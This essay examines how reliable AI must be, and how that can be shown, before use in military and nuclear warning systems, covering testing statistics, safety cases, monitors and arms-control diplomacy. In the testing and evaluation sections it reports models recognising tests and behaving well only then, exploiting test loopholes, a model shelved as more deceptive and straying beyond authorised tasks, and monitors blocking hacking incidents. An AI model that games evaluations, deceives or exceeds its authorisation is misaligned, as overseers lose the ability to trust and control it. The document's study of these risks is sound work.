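Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a critical aircraft system met the required rate of one failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

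The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Three copies of one AI model checking each other would probably not pass this test.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticize the lack of agreed limits of this kind for AI. They trace the older limits to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr suggested that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which ones to accept.

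They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different ways from people. This argument is only partly convincing, since a commander choosing between a model and a tired analyst needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. But copies of a model share the same blind spots, so a model can be more dangerous than people who make mistakes at the same rate.

### What testing can prove

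Suppose a model passes n trials in a row, and the trials are a fair sample of real use. If its true chance of failure on each trial is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving the equation gives the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If it fails once during testing, they need about 4.7 million trials. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

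Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what a tester should believe. If a tester starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another s hours without one is

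t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. A tester can justify more confidence than this only if there were good reasons for it before the test began.

Fixing each failure as it appears isn't enough to show that a system is safe, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would have to restart the count of failure-free running time after each one.

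AI models that give advice can be tested faster than flight controls because they receive inputs less often. Flight controls take in new data at least ten times a second. Butler and Finelli found that if a system received only one input a day and each trial took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. A model that writes a few summaries a day is closer to this case. If each summary takes ten seconds, 400 copies of the model could complete three million trials in less than a day.

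Marking the answers by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 125 years of full-time work. A second AI model could do the marking, but if it missed half of the failures at random, the limit would double to 6/n. If it had the same blind spot as the first model, the test would give no evidence about that kind of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted a similar shift in ordinary software. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now about the simulation and the marking.

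Following good practice does not replace these tests. IEC 61508, a widely used international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also describes extremely high reliability as hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the standard's users still could not agree on how reliable they could infer a system to be when its developers had followed the recommended practices.

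### When real use differs from the test

The 3/n rule assumes the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 99% of real cases resemble the tests and 1% do not. Three million passes would show that the model fails on fewer than one in a million familiar cases. But if it fails on every unfamiliar case, its overall failure rate is 1%, or 10,000 times higher. In a war, new weapons, damaged sensors and reports in unusual formats could easily make more than 1% of cases unfamiliar.

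Average failure rates are even less useful against an enemy. If one radar pattern in a billion fools a model, random testing will almost certainly miss it and the average will hardly change, but an enemy who finds the pattern can use it every time.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only 300,000 of three million passes would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, so testers could rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000. They would also struggle to tell how many tests the model had recognised, because its written reasoning can be unreliable evidence of this, as it was with Claude Mythos 5.

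It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did with real companies' systems. A nuclear warning centre's records include many drills but no real attack, so a model trained on them might treat a real attack as another drill.

Testers can make a test harder for an AI system to recognise by replaying real cases or hiding test questions among ordinary work. They can do this for routine intelligence reports, but not for a nuclear attack.

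### Red-teaming and evaluations

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system fail. This finds rare failures better than random testing does, because the attackers can concentrate on likely weaknesses. But it does not produce a failure rate, since nobody knows how often the same situations would arise in real use.

Two teams working separately can at least estimate how many flaws they have missed. If one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with ten in common, the second team found half of the first team's flaws. It probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so they missed about five. The number missed is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for any team to find.

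Evaluations measure a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tasks, and they are most convincing when a model fails them. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

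This shows that tests can reveal serious problems before a release, and that a company will sometimes act on them even to its own disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that models that pass are safe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but passing shows only that a model met the company's standards on its own tests. An armed force would need separate tests, because its users would give the model different tasks and its enemies would try to make it fail.

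### Tracing hazards and estimating risks

System-theoretic hazard analysis, which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents in which no part failed, starts with the accident to avoid and works backwards. Analysts map who controls what and what information each person or machine receives. For each action, they then ask what would happen if it were omitted, mistimed, taken when unsafe, or stopped too soon.

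In a warning centre, one such action is an officer's report that an alarm is false. The officer might send it too late because the AI summary was long and confusing, or not send it at all because the summary didn't mention that a radar was under repair. Analysts can identify both dangers before anyone builds the system and propose remedies, such as a separate display of sensor faults. But the analysis doesn't show how often either would happen, and analysts may miss some routes to an accident. For example, a map of a hacking test might omit a path from the test network to the internet.

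In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts draw a tree of the events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Suppose they estimate that a summary is misleading in one alarm out of 1,000, that officers fail to notice one misleading summary in ten, and that later checks miss one in 100 of those mistakes. The combined estimate is one undetected mistake in a million alarms. If every estimate is ten times too low, the true figure is one in 1,000.

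Estimates of human error are especially uncertain. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the chance of crew errors, and instead asks manufacturers to check that crews can recognise a problem and have time to respond. Shared weaknesses can also make the combined figure far too low. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses claiming tiny accident probabilities are often wrong, and not because of dishonesty. Such analyses still help in comparing designs, since they show which estimate affects the result most.

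### Proofs about software

Formal verification mathematically proves that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. Littlewood and Strigini identify two limits. A proof may contain a mistake, although better tools can reduce this risk. A proof also applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

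Large AI models are also hard to verify, because nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of a fair summary of a crisis and because developers did not design the models to be easy to analyse. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can verify a system only if they design it with verification in mind.

The ordinary software around a model is better suited to formal proof than the model itself. Engineers could prove, for example, that the program that displays the model's summaries never sends a message to the weapons network. The proof would hold whatever the model wrote, but it would not stop a misleading summary from influencing the officer who read it.

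### Looking inside a model and monitoring it

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn why it gave an answer. If they could fully explain that activity, an armed force would not need tests that resemble every future crisis. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has shifted to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

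Anthropic has strong reasons to want these tools to work and has better access to its own models than any customer, so this is strong evidence against relying on the tools alone. They could still be useful as a second check. A monitor that catches half of a model's misleading summaries would halve the number that reach an officer, which would help as long as the officer didn't become less careful as a result.

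A runtime monitor checks a system as it runs and can block an action or call for help. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, blocking actions as they happened worked better than reading the model's reasoning afterwards. But blocking is less useful against bad advice, because a monitor that can stop an agent from uploading a file can't easily detect that a fluent summary has left out a crucial fact.

### Restricting what a model may do

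An armed force can reduce the harm a model could do, without understanding the model any better, by limiting which data it receives, which actions it can take, when people may use it and who must confirm its output. Nuclear weapon designers take a similar approach when they keep electricity away from the detonator. But every restriction makes the model less useful, and users under pressure may look for ways around the restrictions.

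The strictest proposal comes from Alice Saltini, who, writing for the European Leadership Network, calls for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems until they are fully explainable. Anthropic's researchers no longer make a complete explanation their main goal, so such a moratorium could last indefinitely. It would also not cover intelligence reports written with a chatbot outside NC3, and the most serious publicly known error of 2026 began with such a report.

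A milder restriction is to have a model hand control back to people when it encounters something unfamiliar, but this can fail if many systems do so at once. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic lights. Some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street, and the remote staff meant to help them appear to have been overwhelmed. A major attack could similarly expose many military systems to unfamiliar conditions at once, so the fallback may fail in a war even if it worked when one system was tested.

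### A safety case for a warning summary

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Suppose a warning centre wants a language model to summarise sensor logs and written reports for its duty officers. The safety case's central claim might be that the summaries do not make officers more likely to report a false alarm as a real attack, in peacetime or in a crisis. The table lists what would have to be true for that claim to hold.

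| Premise | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The model can read copies of the data and display text, but do nothing else | Inspection and proofs of the surrounding software | Strong |
| Officers see the satellite and radar readings before the summary | Screen design and drills | Strong |
| The summary rarely omits or invents an important fact | Tests on past and simulated alarms | Moderate |
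| Officers notice most misleading summaries | Trials with tired and hurried officers | Moderate |
| Alarms in a crisis resemble those in the tests | Simulations and expert judgment | **Weakest** |
| Staff repeat the tests for every new version of the model | Written procedures and audits | Strong |

The fifth premise is the weakest because the third and fourth depend on it and almost no real data supports it. Experience would add little, since a warning system that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours would produce only about nine in ten years. If the model summarized all nine correctly, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate on alarms was below about 28%.

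The warning centre could avoid this premise by claiming only that the model is safe for a narrower use. It could use the model's summaries only in peacetime and switch the model off when a crisis begins. The safety case would then depend on someone recognising the crisis in time and on officers still knowing how to work without the model. The centre would also lose the model when officers had the most to read. Alternatively, the model could list only faulty sensors and missing reports, which officers can check, and the officers would judge the alarm themselves.

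Even a good safety case needs a limit on how much extra risk is acceptable. If nobody has set that limit, a system's developers can adjust the standard to fit the evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West think this has already happened, and that AI developers use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in weaker senses than safety engineers do.

### Should generative AI control weapons?

The largest recent study of this problem is the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of American experts. It compares the 97% accuracy of a leading image-recognition model with a common requirement of no more than one error in a billion, and concludes that better machine learning alone can't reach that standard. The rest of the system has to compensate for the model's errors, for example with radar that still works when a camera-based model fails.

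The comparison is rough because the 97% is a share of individual pictures in a benchmark, while the aviation limit is a rate of catastrophic failures per hour, and most mislabelled pictures would not cause a crash. The conclusion still seems right. If every safeguard failed 3% of the time, it would take six fully independent safeguards to bring the chance of all of them failing together below one in a billion.

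The National Academies committee also wanted models to estimate their own uncertainty and recognise unfamiliar inputs, so that the rest of the system could take over. But it warned that these methods rely on assumptions that nobody can check before the system is in use. It found that large general-purpose models fell short of safety standards, partly because their size makes it almost impossible to trace an error to its cause. The study covers what was known at the end of 2024 and concentrates on physical systems such as cars and medical robots, so it gives little information about how often the models of late 2026 make mistakes. Anthropic's statement suggests that mistakes are still difficult to trace to their causes.

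In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) argues that governments should prohibit the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, which are false outputs that it presents as fact. According to Carchidi's summary, her reasons are that generative models are too often wrong, may give different answers to the same question, and lack the kind of reasoning needed to deal with great uncertainty. She also argues that drones went through 30 years of military research, while companies sold generative AI to the public without a comparable period of testing in increasingly realistic conditions.

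*Assured autonomy (2025)* distinguishes between plausible answers and answers that satisfy a task's rules. A language model produces the most plausible continuation of a text, which is fine for a first draft but may break the rules of a task such as allocating scarce resources.

Cummings's argument is strongest when a model's output leads directly to an attack. It is harder to apply to other uses because the words "direct" and "guide" could cover a model that suggests a target to a person. Inconsistency alone is a weak reason for a ban, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

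The main reply is that assurance concerns the whole system and its limited use. A component that fails once in 100 uses may be acceptable if it can do little harm and an independent part can catch the failure. The National Academies study supports this approach, as does the design of nuclear weapons. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, also favours strict governance and testing of AI weapons over outright bans, but still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

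The reply works only if the other parts can catch the failure. In an article for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argues that the distinction between an autonomous weapon and a decision aid is often superficial, because automation bias makes the person in between a weaker check. She concludes that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is also too unreliable for a decision aid. Her conclusion goes too far for an analyst who has a day to check the original documents, but it is much more convincing for an officer who has two minutes and may have no way to check anything.

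A large model can have a credible safety case when its mistakes are reversible and people have the time and independent information to find them. No current method can support such a case for a model that controls a weapon, or for one whose summary could persuade a leader within minutes that a nuclear attack has begun.

### American and British testing rules

American rules are strictest for nuclear weapons themselves. The Department of Defense manual *DoDM 3150.02* (2014, last changed in 2021) requires measures to prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release in all normal conditions and credible accidents. Each nuclear weapon system needs its own formally approved safety rules. The Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-118* applies similar caution to ordinary equipment used with nuclear weapons. The Air Force's safety centre must approve any modification that could affect the equipment's software or the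 features that keep a weapon under control. This rule would be hard to apply to a commercial AI model that changes every few months.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against an enemy that adapts, and further testing after changes. It covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a chatbot that an analyst uses to write an intelligence report.

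A broader standard for military systems, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest, and defines how much risk is acceptable. Its 2012 edition calls for more analysis of software that has more control over a hazard. That makes sense for machinery, but it can underrate the risk from a model that controls nothing but strongly influences the person in charge.

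Britain relies more on safety cases. Its Ministry of Defence expects contractors to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use, and to make the risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Since November 2024, a separate directive, JSP 936, has set rules for dependable AI across British defence, not only in weapons.

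In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the ministry's own research laboratory, explains that engineers can measure the reliability of some software, but probably not all of it. A general standard is therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a contractor who only follows the standard may miss a chance to measure and reduce a risk. With AI, too, testers can measure how often a model misreads routine reports, even if they can't measure how it would behave in a nuclear crisis.

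### A proposed framework for nuclear command and control

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard assessment for any AI that the United States adds to NC3 or uses to maintain its warheads. It would have three main parts:

- measuring how often a model invents information, using data like that in its real job, some of which would be secret
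- testing models together with their operators, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure
- simulating attacks on the model and its operators, such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions

US Strategic Command, the Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in the nuclear programme and currently has no members chosen for their AI expertise.

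Testing the model and its operators together is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it would test the premise that officers notice misleading summaries. The framework would also apply stricter oversight to decision aids and warning systems than to software that models how warheads age. But the proposal does not set limits on how often a model may invent information, or how many misleading summaries officers may miss, before the military must reject the model. Setting those limits before the tests begin is more important because Strategic Command would both use the AI and be one of its two main assessors.

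## What can states do about failures they cannot rule out?

Testing cannot rule out every dangerous failure in a large AI model, so governments also need ways to stop a failure from leading to war. Most of what they have agreed so far is meant to keep a machine from launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Measures against misleading advice from AI or a clash between drones are mostly still proposals.

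### Promises of human control

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists several US commitments to human control of nuclear weapons. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

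These promises cover different steps. Suppose an AI summary leads a president to believe, wrongly, that missiles are on their way, and officers carry out the president's order to retaliate. Humans would have made the decision and carried it out, so neither the statement with Xi nor the act would have prevented the mistake. The 2022 review also covers the information a president receives, but an officer who passed on the summary without checking it might satisfy the review's wording. The Trump administration repeated the review's promise in May 2026.

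The table shows what each nuclear-armed state has said and how it voted in December 2025 on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems.

| State | Public position on human control | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" (2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024) and over "all relevant weapons systems" (2025) | Abstained |
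| France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Against |
| Britain | The same, and human political control "at all times" (2022) | Against |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

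The states disagree about what human control means. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. That objection suits a government that wants few limits, but it has some basis. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, also found little clarity about the key terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, a human in the loop has meant in practice someone who checks and analyses what the warning system reports, as well as someone who decides whether to launch.

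### The votes at the United Nations

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), not just of the launch decision. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems will not "autonomously initiate" decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also ties these demands to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The wider scope and the link to disarmament may explain why governments that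 had already promised human control still voted against the resolution.

The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. It said the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*). The nuclear powers did not attend.

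### Turning the principle into rules

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, have little wish to delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to other people or to machines. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order a launch. If this is right, states will probably keep their promises of human control, but they were unlikely to give up that control even without the promises.

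The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 is a more realistic kind of failure. People read the report, passed it on and prepared to act on it, so human control alone did not stop the error until officials checked the evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks how much control people have when leaders depend on AI assessments, or must use AI just to keep up. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes the problem worse.

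A government could ban AI from everything a leader sees, but it would lose the benefits too. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to choose might decide more carefully with an AI tool that compares the likely damage from different options. Narrower rules could keep some of these benefits. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) proposes the first two rules in the table, and the third is close to Shanahan's call for analysts to disclose their use of AI. The fourth follows from the value of independent warnings.

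| Rule | Failure it could prevent | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI warning software physically separate from launch systems | A software error triggers a launch | A leader believes a false warning |
| Do not use AI to choose nuclear targets | A model omits a cautious option or picks a disastrous target | A conventional strike hits nuclear forces |
| Label every report that AI helped to write | A leader mistakes a chatbot's guess for an analyst's finding | Everyone believes a labelled but false report |
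| Show officers at least one sensor reading that no AI has interpreted | One model's error looks like agreement between sensors | The sensor itself is faulty |

Kimball also wants automated "firebreaks", which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approved it. A firebreak against launching is fairly easy to define because a launch order is a specific message, but one against escalation is much harder. For example, software cannot block a strike on a nuclear warning radar if its database lists the radar as part of an ordinary air-defence system.

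### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for such gaps without waiting for its rivals. One way is a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent study of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold these reviews periodically and include AI in them.

Reviewers could once assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central and that testers can validate new technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It adds that AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expert.

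A review would be most useful against indirect integration, in which AI affects nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Reviewers could take a recent warning or war plan and trace every report and database it drew on. They might find that three apparently separate assessments had all used the same model.

But a review describes a system at one point in time. If a country reviewed its forces every five years and its suppliers updated their models every six months, about ten new versions would arrive between reviews. The review would therefore have to set rules for approving updates. The results would be mostly secret, so a rival would learn little from them, though it would still benefit if the review prevented an accidental launch.

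### Longer decision time

More time gives people a better chance of catching errors from any source, including AI. Suppose staff can expose half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes. One in 16 would still look real after 20 minutes, and about one in 4,000 after an hour. But intercontinental missiles arrive in less than an hour, so a leader who waited that long would have to accept that any real missiles would land first.

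Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. This would do more to prevent a launch on a false warning than any promise about AI, and it would work even if nobody understood the fault. Abandoning these plans is much easier for a state whose submarines would survive an attack than for one that expects to lose most of its weapons. Kimball's proposal fits the principle in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) that a state should judge the risks of AI in the context of its wider nuclear posture. The same warning software is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch within minutes.

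Extra time does not help with an error that the staff have no way to find, such as one that a model makes in a report and repeats when it checks the report.

### Calls after an accident

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communication link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Such a link could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack.

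A hotline works only if governments use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries' armed forces had telephone links, but Pakistan complained that India had not alerted it immediately, and India publicly admitted the error only two days later. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

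After an accident involving AI, the side responsible may not know what went wrong. States could agree that the first call must say that leaders did not order the attack, that they have switched the system off, and when they will share its records. Callers would also need a way to prove their identity, because AI can imitate a leader's voice.

A phone call cannot stop an exchange of fire that lasts a few minutes, so automated forces would need a built-in limit, such as a rule that they stop after returning fire five times and wait for instructions from a person. This could halt a growing exchange while it was still fairly small.

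### Rules for ships and drones

Confidence-building measures make states' behaviour more predictable without necessarily limiting their weapons. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They also agreed to give warning of dangerous activities and to meet regularly to discuss incidents.

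Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could require uncrewed ships to keep a minimum distance from crewed ones and to show a signal when no person is steering. States could also announce areas where their drones may fire without human approval. These rules would address accidents between machines, as well as ordinary manoeuvres that look like attacks.

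A captain can read the rules and apply them to an unusual situation, but a navy would have to build them into its drones' software, which might behave unexpectedly. Governments could also abuse the agreement by blaming a deliberate attack on a malfunction. Models in Payne's simulated crises produced similar reasoning about using accidents as cover. To prevent such abuse, the agreement could make each state as responsible for its drones as for its crews.

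The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader and voluntary. States that endorse it say they should test military AI throughout its working life and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This is a sensible response to emergent failures, but the declaration does not specify how much testing is enough. Kimball notes that an early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version omitted this. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration but seems to be giving it little attention.

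In a 2024 War on the Rocks article, Scharre and Michael Depp also urged the United States to seek agreements about placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. A ban would remove the danger that such a vehicle malfunctions or gets lost with a warhead on board. It would also be easier to check than many rules about software, since a large underwater drone needs a factory, a port and sea trials.

### What inspectors could see

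Governments can observe hardware and behaviour much better than software. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres, and a ship's crew can film a drone that comes too close. Published laws, budgets and training manuals can show whether a promise has led to formal rules, though not whether officers follow them.

Kimball suggests that the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their numbers of long-range launchers. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. Other states could check these numbers largely from a distance. A freeze could slow an arms race driven by fear that AI could track launchers, but a government that thought its own had become easier to find would have a strong reason to leave the freeze.

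Inspectors cannot verify human control the way they count missiles. They could watch an officer approve each step at a command centre, but after they left, someone could change a setting so that the system no longer waited for approval. Such a change may take minutes and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph, unlike a missile field, which takes years to build.

Cryptography can solve a small part of this problem. An inspector could record a file's hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matched at the next visit, the inspector would know that the file had not changed, but not whether the command centre would use that file in a crisis, whether another model runs elsewhere, or how the model would respond to an unfamiliar warning.

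Secrecy also limits inspection, because a state that let a rival study its warning software might reveal how to fool that software. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) recommends regular reports and independent audits. A state's own auditors could see more than foreign inspectors, but a rival would have less reason to believe them.

### Diplomacy in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020. In May the five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus for the third time in a row. According to Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers had insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. He wrote in September that nuclear-armed states had held no sustained talks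 about putting the human-control principle into practice.

Talks on conventional weapons have also moved slowly. In November a UN-backed meeting in Geneva extended its discussions of autonomous weapons by two years, and Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). SIPRI notes that after more than ten years of these talks, states agree on some principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

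On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, but Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. If the compact included military AI, disclosure could warn one country about a flaw that another had found in a commercial model they both use, but armed forces may be reluctant to reveal such flaws.

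### Is AI a good subject for agreement?

Perry World House thinks talks on AI in nuclear forces may be more promising than other nuclear diplomacy. Concern about AI has already produced modest agreements, including the statement by Biden and Xi, while talks on limiting weapons have stalled. China also has a stake in the subject as a leading AI power. AI companies have published some of their standards and testing methods, so negotiators could refer to these without exposing secret military programmes.

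Rapid technical change could make an agreement obsolete. Perry World House considers this problem overstated because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, though Maven's rapid spread is a reason to doubt that. An agreement that names particular models could become outdated within months, while one that requires two independent sensors or a telephone call after an accident could last much longer.

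The case against relying on pledges is that states most readily agree to those that change little. A leader who never intended to automate a launch gives up nothing by promising not to. A ban on AI advice during a nuclear crisis would change more, but a government that feared falling behind could secretly break it. One of Lin's principles is to recognise how hard such international agreements are to verify.

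This objection is strong against cutting one's own defences in return for a rival's promise about software, but much weaker against measures that help a state whatever its rival does, such as fail-safe reviews and independent sensors. Rules for drones at sea are also easier to defend, because crews can see many violations. Even a pledge that foreigners cannot check may have some effect at home, since Congress can use section 1638 to ask the Pentagon where a human must act before a launch and what that person will have seen.
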